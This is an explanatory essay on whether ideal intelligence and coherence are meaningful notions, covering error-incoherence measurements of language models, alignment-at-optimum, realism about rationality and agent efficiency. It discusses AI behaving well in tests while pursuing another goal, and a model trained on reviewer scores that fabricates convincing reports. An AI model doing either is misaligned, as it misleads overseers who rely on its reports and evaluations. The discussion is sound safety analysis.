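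| Model's answers | Average error | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Each option equally often | 1.5 | 0.75 | 50% |
| A 90% of the time, B 10% | 0.2 | 0.18 | 90% |

The model with the highest error-incoherence is also right most often, so a high figure doesn't mean that a model makes many mistakes. Hägele and colleagues used a logarithmic measure for their main multiple-choice results and found similar patterns with squared error.

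They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, all from 2025. The tasks included science questions (GPQA), 5,700 general-knowledge questions (MMLU), 500 programming problems (SWE-bench Verified), and questions such as whether the model would accept changes to its training objectives. They collected at least 30 answers to most questions.

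Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions on every task where the researchers measured it. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was similar. However, telling the models to reason for longer slightly lowered error-incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4.

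The results for model size were mixed. As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors on easy MMLU questions became more coherent. Their errors on the hardest questions became less coherent, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained transformers with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger models had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster, so variance made up a growing share of the error.

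Averaging several answers reduces variance without affecting bias. With 32 answers, variance falls to 1/32, which would lower the error-incoherence in the table's last row from 90% to 22%. An agent acting in the world usually can't do this, because it can't undo an action and try again. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on hard tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they worry that bias could dominate when people train AI on a badly chosen objective.

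*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), one of several critical replies on the forum LessWrong, objects that the measure doesn't capture what people usually mean by incoherence. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 makes almost purely incoherent errors, but so few that it could still carry out a harmful plan. The critic also considers the evidence on model size mixed at best. In Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest.

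The researchers accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence" throughout. They still think it would be good news if a powerful model's errors were mostly variance, because its bad behaviour would be less likely to add up over time. They consider the result on length much more robust than the results on size. A system that behaved well in tests in order to pursue another goal later would be harder to assess, because these tests would record neither bias nor variance.

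According to *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, the experimental results fit an explanation that has nothing to do with the models, so they can't support conclusions about the models. This worry is reasonable for the programming measure. On a single software test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so if a model's pass rate rises from 20% to 90%, its error-incoherence does too. This effect can't fully explain the results, because the longer and shorter answers had similar accuracy. The critique *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines failures that have different causes and need different remedies.

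The study also measures variance, which is different from the consistency that money-pump arguments require. An agent that swaps apples, bananas and carrots in a circle, identically every time, has no variance, but anyone can take its money. So the results don't directly test whether capable agents act as if they maximise expected utility. They are more relevant to the restated argument about long tasks, because they suggest that the failures of today's models become less consistent as tasks get longer.

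### Why closer to the ideal can be worse

Even if AI systems become more consistent as they become more capable, a system close to the ideal may not get most of the ideal's benefits. In their 1956 theorem about the second best, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that if one condition for the best outcome can't be met, meeting the others may no longer be the best choice. For example, an efficient market requires both competition and a proper price on pollution. If a polluting monopoly pays nothing for the damage it does, breaking it up may make matters worse, because lower prices lead to more output and therefore more pollution.

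In papers from 2017 and 2018, the philosophers Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel studied a similar problem for beliefs. Coherent beliefs obey the laws of probability. They asked whether people who can't be fully coherent gain anything by becoming more coherent, and found that it depends on how people do it. Suppose a forecaster gives both rain and no rain a probability of 0.6. The two should add up to 1, and someone could sell the forecaster a bet on each outcome for £1.20 in total, when only one of the bets will pay out £1.

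| Probability of rain, of no rain | Excess over 1 | Squared error if it rains | Squared error if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.55, 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.9, 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.45 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both changes that leave an excess of 0.1 halve the sure loss, from 20p to 10p. Moving to 0.55 and 0.55, straight towards the nearest coherent beliefs, also makes the forecast more accurate whatever the weather, but moving to 0.9 and 0.2 makes it nearly three times as inaccurate if the day stays dry. Getting closer to coherence therefore guarantees better accuracy only if the beliefs move in the right direction, and an agent with millions of connected beliefs may not be able to find that direction. Thorstad has argued that limited agents often have to give up some accuracy to become more coherent, for instance by using simpler beliefs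 or fewer ways of thinking.

This weakens the inference in step 4 from an ideal agent to a nearly ideal one. Training that removes one inconsistency may expose another that the first had cancelled out. And if an AI has a harmful goal, a change that makes it better at pursuing that goal is an improvement for the AI but not for people.

### What perfect training would produce

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger defined an objective as "outer aligned at optimum" if every model that gets the best possible score on it is trying to do what its designers want. He later described this optimum as the limit of perfect training and unlimited data. He treated inner alignment as a separate problem, which is whether the model that training actually produces pursues the objective at all.

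The definition can reveal a fault in an objective before anyone trains on it. Suppose a company trains an AI to write reports, and reviewers score each report 1 if they approve it and 0 if they don't. They approve 90% of honest reports and every perfectly convincing fabrication. A model that writes only such fabrications gets the highest possible average score, so the objective isn't aligned at optimum.

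A common objection is that no real training run reaches the optimum. If a weaker model's fabrications fool the reviewers only half the time, it scores 0.9 on average when it is honest and 0.5 when it fabricates, so training makes it honest. Training continues to favour honesty until the model's fabrications succeed more than 90% of the time. The researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that designers don't need an objective that is safe when a model maximises it perfectly, because an objective is a tool for shaping the model during training. But if systems keep improving, the company in this example needs to know how close its model is to the point where fabrication scores higher than honesty, and it can't learn that from the definition.

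An objective that is aligned at optimum can also produce a bad model. Suppose the reviewers now approve every honest report and no fabricated ones. Every model with the maximum score is then honest. But a model with an average score of 0.999 may still fabricate one report in a thousand, and the fabricated reports could include every report on a rare but dangerous kind of fault.

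## Whether ideal intelligence is a meaningful notion

A skeptic of arguments about perfectly intelligent agents may think that the phrase has no definite meaning, that the claims about such agents are false, or that the claims are true but are no help in understanding machines anyone could build. These objections need different answers. "An agent with unlimited memory and unlimited time" may have no definite score until someone specifies the order in which the limits are taken, which a better definition would fix. Hutter's conjecture that AIXI was weakly optimal in all computable environments had a definite meaning, and Orseau proved it false. The guarantee for Levin search is true, but its constant can be too large for the guarantee to be useful in practice.

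Different objections to the notion of ideal intelligence are easy to confuse. For example, AIXI is incomputable, which is a good reason to doubt that we can learn much from it about real machines, but that doesn't make its definition vague.

### Momentum and fitness

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo gave the name "realism about rationality" to a way of thinking he had noticed among people who worry about advanced AI. Realists, in Ngo's sense, think intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Momentum has a simple, exact theory. A 2-kilogram ball moving at 3 metres per second has a momentum of 6 kilogram-metres per second, whatever it is made of. Fitness, roughly the number of descendants an organism can expect to leave, is just as important in biology, but nobody can calculate it from a few basic traits because it depends on the organism's whole body, its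 genes and its surroundings.

Ngo listed beliefs that would seem natural to a realist, including that a simple and powerful theory describes intelligence in general, that there is an ideal decision theory, and that advanced AI will very likely be an agent. Another is that a given body of evidence justifies one objective degree of belief, even for a reasoner with limited computing power. A realist would also tend to think that morality is like mathematics, and that contradictory preferences are bad even when they never lead to a loss. Ngo didn't claim that all these beliefs were false. One of his main reasons for doubt was that human and animal minds are messy, and so are neural networks, the closest imitation anyone had built.

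AIXI looks like a counterexample, since its definition fits on one line. Ngo set it aside as a brute-force approach, just as he wouldn't count physics as a simple yet powerful description of biology. Physics governs everything a rabbit does, but nobody uses it to work out why rabbits have long ears. This is a good reason to deny that AIXI explains how real minds work, but not to deny that it is well defined, at least once someone has chosen a universal machine.

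Ngo also described an argument with a friend, who thought that a contradiction in someone's values would break their thinking if their brain were many times larger. Ngo replied that a much smarter agent might still be a loose collection of parts, as people are, and that there might be no single correct way to scale a person up. Without a single correct way, the limit may not be well defined. If someone would reach one set of values after gaining a better memory and a different set after gaining more time to reflect, the question of what they would value in the limit has no answer until we choose how to scale them up.

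By 2020, Ngo preferred a clearer statement of his view that he had made in reply to a critic. He distinguished how lawlike the best description of intelligence will be from whether intelligence is well defined in the limit, and reserved the name "realism about rationality" for the view that it is well defined in the limit. He accepted fitness as a good concept, but said he was not a realist about "perfect fitness".

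Suppose a bird on the mainland lays n eggs, and each egg has a chance of 1 − n/20 of producing a chick that survives. The best number is ten, which gives five survivors on average. On an island with more food, the chance is 1 − n/40, and the best number is 20, which gives ten survivors on average. On the mainland, a nest of 20 eggs would produce no survivors. The best number depends on the place, and laying more and more eggs doesn't bring a bird closer to perfect fitness.

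Intelligence differs in that an intelligent agent can find out which environment it is in and adapt. A bird that judged the food supply before laying could lay the best number of eggs in either place. An ideal agent is therefore less tied to a particular environment than an ideal number of eggs is. But adapting doesn't always help, because an agent may fall into a trap before it learns which environment it is in.

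### What a theory of the ideal would be good for

Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought Ngo had misdescribed the disagreement. Demski considered rationality more like fitness than like momentum, but pointed out that biologists still study fitness. He also denied that MIRI's research was mainly about perfect rationality. In his view, researchers had inherited that ideal from Bayesian decision theory and were trying to make it more realistic. Logical induction, for instance, is about reasoners with limited time, and *Embedded Agency* is about agents whose models of the world have to fit inside that world.

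Ngo answered that this approach won't make much progress if its starting point is incoherent. The objection is weak against Solomonoff's predictor but more serious for AIXI, whose behaviour can depend entirely on the choice of universal machine.

Rohin Shah doubted that having a mathematical theory of rationality would help to make AI safe, while Ngo seemed to doubt that there was one to discover, according to *Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki. Shah argued that people build complicated things in layers, and that this works only if each layer is very reliable. For example, a programmer who writes "x + y" in Python can ignore how the chip does the addition. An imprecise theory supports only conclusions close to the theory itself. Natural selection explains why overusing antibiotics makes them less effective, but someone who wants to know how antidepressants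 work does better to study animals that take them. Shah suspected that theories of rationality would always be imprecise, and that real AI systems were at least two layers away from them.

The arithmetic supports Shah's concern. If each layer has a 90% chance of working and failures are independent, ten layers have only a 35% chance of all working. Daniel Filan, another participant in the discussion, replied that a layer can tolerate faults in the one below, as a computer can keep working when some of its transistors fail. For example, if three independent copies of a component each work 90% of the time, at least two work 97% of the time. But an engineer can plan for faults only by knowing roughly how common they are, and a theorem about a limit doesn't provide that if it gives no rate of convergence.

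Another participant doubted that good reasoning has a simple ideal form, because algorithms don't get simpler as they get better. The standard way to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps. A more complicated method takes about n^2.8, and far more complicated ones take about n^2.4. For tables with 1,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, these methods take about a billion, 250 million and 16 million steps. Perhaps each further improvement requires a longer program, and the exponents approach a limit that no program reaches.

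Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI alignment, replied that people could still understand such a situation. They might prove what the limit is and that programs must grow without bound as they approach it, even though no ideal program exists. She compared a theory of intelligence to complexity theory, which helps programmers judge what is worth attempting even though it doesn't supply the best algorithm for a problem. Ngo had suggested that the theory would yield only obvious conclusions, for example that agents with more compute perform better. Kosoy thought it could do much more, because she traced AI risk to very general features of optimisation rather than the details of any particular machine.

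Cryptography was her strongest example. Researchers can't prove outright that most codes are secure, but they have shown that the security of many depends on a few well-studied conjectures. However, cryptographers design their systems to satisfy the assumptions of their theorems. Issa Rice's wiki suggests that Shah's case may also need the premise that even a precise theory is hard to apply to systems built without it. Neural networks are such systems, because training determines their inner workings and no theorem closely guides the training. The comparison with cryptography is therefore too optimistic unless designers change how they build AI.

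### What expected utility theory predicts

In a written conversation on 14 September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about whether expected utility theory is good enough to support forecasts about AI. Yudkowsky's forecasts relied on "consequentialism", by which he meant choosing actions for their expected results. Ngo asked what successful predictions people had made with the theory.

Yudkowsky first cited the Apollo programme as evidence that a simple pattern of pursuing goals can work in very unfamiliar situations, since people went to the Moon with brains that evolution had shaped for life on the savanna. When Ngo repeated that he wanted predictions, Yudkowsky said that the theory's deep predictions coincide with things people already knew for shallower reasons. For example, the theory predicts that someone who wants money will look for another way to make it if a new rule blocks one. He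 added that natural selection and human beings were the only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, and that everyone had already seen the results of both.

Ngo replied that a theory with such strong implications for future machines ought to reveal something new about the examples we already have. People easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits facts they already know, and testing new predictions is the best protection against this. Yudkowsky asked what new prediction had ever come from the idea of probability. Ngo suggested applications of the central limit theorem, which explains why averages of many independent measurements tend to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky said that by this standard he could count every optimisation algorithm that uses expected utility in his favour, though he considered that too easy a way to win the argument.

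These algorithms show that the theory is useful to designers. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system with rewards, many methods use the rule that a situation is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best situation the agent can reach next. But the designers chose that rule, so its success doesn't show that a network trained in some other way will start to weigh outcomes by their probabilities.

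Expected utility theory is also definite enough to make sharp predictions about people, some of which are wrong. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in 1979 that most people they asked preferred a guaranteed 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but also preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second pair of options is a one-in-four chance of the first pair, so these choices violate the independence condition, and no assignment of utilities fits both. Yudkowsky's version, that people want some things more than others and act on what they expect, is loose enough to fit this result, but many rival theories predict the same. That version is true of people, but it doesn't establish how closely a future machine would resemble a perfect maximiser.

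The argument continued in a written exchange included in a later discussion between Shah and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky wrote that probability theory and Newton's theory of gravity are different kinds of ideas and should meet different standards. He argued that we should ask how we know that the planets behave as Newton's equations describe, rather than ask Newton to prove that calculus is powerful by pointing to something valuable it has produced. Similarly, he thought Ngo should ask how we know that real systems come close to the abstraction.

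Ngo answered that one must first ask whether the abstraction makes sense at all. He compared consequentialism to the theory of self-organisation and to the investor George Soros's theory of reflexivity, which describes how beliefs in a market change the market. He thought both were too loosely defined to make reliable predictions outside a few special cases, and he wanted evidence that consequentialism was a more precise concept. A full explanation would have been best, but because that was difficult, he had asked for impressive predictions instead, much as one might ask someone to bet on a claim.

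Ngo later wrote in a comment on his 2018 essay that his position had changed dramatically. He now held something very close to the realism he had criticised, though he said he would have to reread the essay to see exactly how close. He thought people should treat sociology, ethics and related subjects much more like physics, and he favoured a broad study of intelligent agency, with game theory as a central example. However, he didn't answer the essay's arguments in the comment, or specify whether he now thinks intelligence is well defined in the limit or only that it has a deep theory.

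### Why no method is best at every problem

The no-free-lunch theorem, which Towell used against Chollet, may seem to rule out ideal intelligence. David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 version concerns methods for searching a finite set of options, each with a value. A method chooses which option to check next based on the values it has already found. Wolpert and Macready proved that all methods that never check the same option twice do equally well on average across every possible assignment of values, with each assignment counted equally. This holds for any measure of success that depends only on the values found.

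Suppose there are three boxes in a row, and each one either contains a coin or is empty, which gives eight possible arrangements. A searcher may open two boxes and hopes to find at least one coin. The searcher could open the left and middle boxes, or the left and right ones. Either method fails only if both opened boxes are empty, which happens in two of the eight arrangements, so each succeeds in six. Choosing the second box based on what was in the first doesn't help, because each of the other two is still equally likely to be full or empty.

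Now suppose the middle box always matches at least one of its neighbours. This excludes two arrangements, one with a coin only in the middle and one with coins only at the ends. A searcher who opens the left and middle boxes finds a coin in four of the remaining six arrangements, while a searcher who opens the left and right boxes finds a coin in five. The second method is now better because the middle box is likely to match the left one, which the searcher has already opened.

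The theorem therefore rules out a method that beats the others without assumptions about the problems it will face, but not a best method for a particular weighting of problems. Weighting every problem equally is itself an extreme assumption, because it puts most of the weight on sequences with hardly any pattern. Fewer than one in 1,000 strings of 100 bits, for example, have a program shorter than 90 bits.

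The Legg-Hutter score can't weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many computable environments and equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Any weights with a finite total must favour some environments over others, so there can be a highest average score, which depends on the weights. The theorem doesn't apply to Solomonoff's prior, because that prior favours sources with short programs. The success of science is good evidence that our world has patterns of some kind, but it doesn't show that these weights, or any one universal machine, are the right choice.

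### Generality without a single capacity

Even if we can average an agent's performance over many tasks, a single real capacity called intelligence may not explain the result. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) separate three assumptions behind tests of AI: generality, that a system should do well across a broad range of tasks; stability, that some fixed set of tasks can represent capability; and realism, that success comes from an underlying property, intelligence. They defend generality as a basis for evaluation and find little support for the other two.

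Part of their evidence is that models with higher scores on the ARC puzzles didn't always do better on LMArena, a test based on which answers people prefer, or on practical tasks such as extracting information from text. The LMArena comparison is weak evidence against realism, because people may prefer an answer for its style. The results on practical tasks are more relevant, but they could also mean that ARC poorly measures a capacity that does exist.

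Their better argument is that performance on different tests can rise and fall together without a common cause. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this point about human intelligence in 1916. Suppose there are ten unrelated skills, each equally common, and every test requires six of them. A person's score is the number of required skills they have. Any two tests share at least two skills, so their scores have a correlation of at least one third (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), even though no general ability is involved.

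If intelligence is a bundle of this kind, the skills could grow at different rates, so "as intelligence grows without end" doesn't describe a single path. This is a problem for anyone who extrapolates from people to ideal minds along a single line. It doesn't affect the definition of AIXI, because the Legg-Hutter score is an agent's average success over environments, whatever produces that success. Dhar and colleagues give Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as an example of the general approach. One can therefore reject realism about intelligence as a single capacity and still define an agent with the highest average score.

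Dhar and colleagues define generality as a model's average performance over tasks, which requires weighting the tasks, as the Legg-Hutter score does. Because two models can have the same average even if one fails on easy tasks and the other on hard ones, they add a second measure, based on how narrowly a model's successes are spread along a scale of difficulty. A model that solves the easy tasks and fails beyond a clear point counts as more general than one with scattered successes.

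By this second measure, a less capable model can be more general. Suppose one model solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, while another solves every task up to difficulty 10. The first has a narrower spread, so by the formula it is about 32 times as general. The measure describes how predictable a model's failures are, so it can't define an ideal agent unless we combine it with a measure of how much the agent can do.

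### Agents that we can't outguess

Some arguments about very capable AI can use a relative notion, which Yudkowsky calls efficiency, instead of an ideal agent. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, on the website Arbital, defines an agent as efficient relative to an observer, within some domain, if it never makes a real error that the observer could systematically predict. For beliefs, this means that the observer can't tell in advance whether the agent's estimates will be too high or too low. For actions, it means that the observer can't think of a plan that would serve the agent's preferences better than the agent's own plan.

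Market prices are the standard example. Suppose a share costs £100 and will be worth either £90 or £110 in a month, with equal probability. The price will certainly be wrong by £10, but a trader who knows only this can't expect to profit from it. If traders learned that the higher value was 80% likely, the expected value would be £106 and, ignoring interest and risk, they would buy until the price was close to that. An employee who has seen the company's accounts may know that the shares will fall to £90. The price is then efficient relative to the public but not relative to the employee.

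Suppose a friend says the shares are bound to rise because the company's new phone is popular. If everybody knows about the phone, the price should already reflect its popularity. The same reasoning applies to a capable AI. If someone predicts that an AI designed to make paperclips will adopt a plan that yields a million of them, and we can see a workable plan that yields two million, we should doubt the prediction. This reasoning doesn't assume that the AI will find the best possible plan, or even that one exists. The game where players score whatever number they name has no ideal player, but an agent that is efficient relative to us will name a number at least as high as any we can think of.

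We can't infer from an agent's efficiency how close it is to the truth or to the best possible performance. The share price may be far from what the shares turn out to be worth, and a better-informed trader may be able to beat the market easily. Similarly, an AI whose errors we can't predict may be far below the limit set by the evidence, and another machine may be able to exploit it. We also can't conclude that the AI maximises one expected utility, because its preferences might contain a circle that we aren't clever enough to find. The definition of efficiency for actions can't settle this, because it assumes that the agent has preferences by which we can rank plans.

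KataGo shows that a system can suddenly lose its efficiency without changing, because people learn something new about it. Before Wang and colleagues found the ring attack, an ordinary player had no way to identify a mistake in KataGo's play. Afterward, anyone who had learned the attack could foresee defeats that the program didn't predict. Evidence that nobody has yet outguessed a system is therefore much weaker than a proof that nobody can.

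A logical inductor has a more exact property of this kind, defined relative to a class of fast traders instead of the observer. Its guarantee covers only the traders' long-run profits, so a relative notion can still be a claim about a limit.

Arbital gives perfect tic-tac-toe players as an example of efficient agents, but describes agents with efficient plans as unknown outside very limited domains. Companies don't qualify, even with thousands of clever employees. A company's share price often rises just after it dismisses its chief executive, because investors had known for years of a better plan but had no way to carry it out.

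One reader commenting on the Arbital page offers a proof that a superintelligence would be efficient at every task. The reader argues that it would correct any bias it knew about and would, by definition, be better than people at predicting its own remaining errors, so it would already have corrected any error we could foresee. The second premise assumes most of what the proof is meant to show. The proof also doesn't account for the time checking takes, and a machine with a deadline may reasonably leave a small bias uncorrected.

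Another commenter objects that few arguments about superintelligence depend on efficiency, because a system can be smarter than people in some ways but not all, and the safety problem doesn't change in kind when it becomes smarter in every way. Someone replies by defending efficiency as a short answer to anyone who expects a very capable AI to overlook something obvious, but concedes that it is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs. For example, an AI that can break into any bank's computers is dangerous even if people can easily predict its mistakes at chess.
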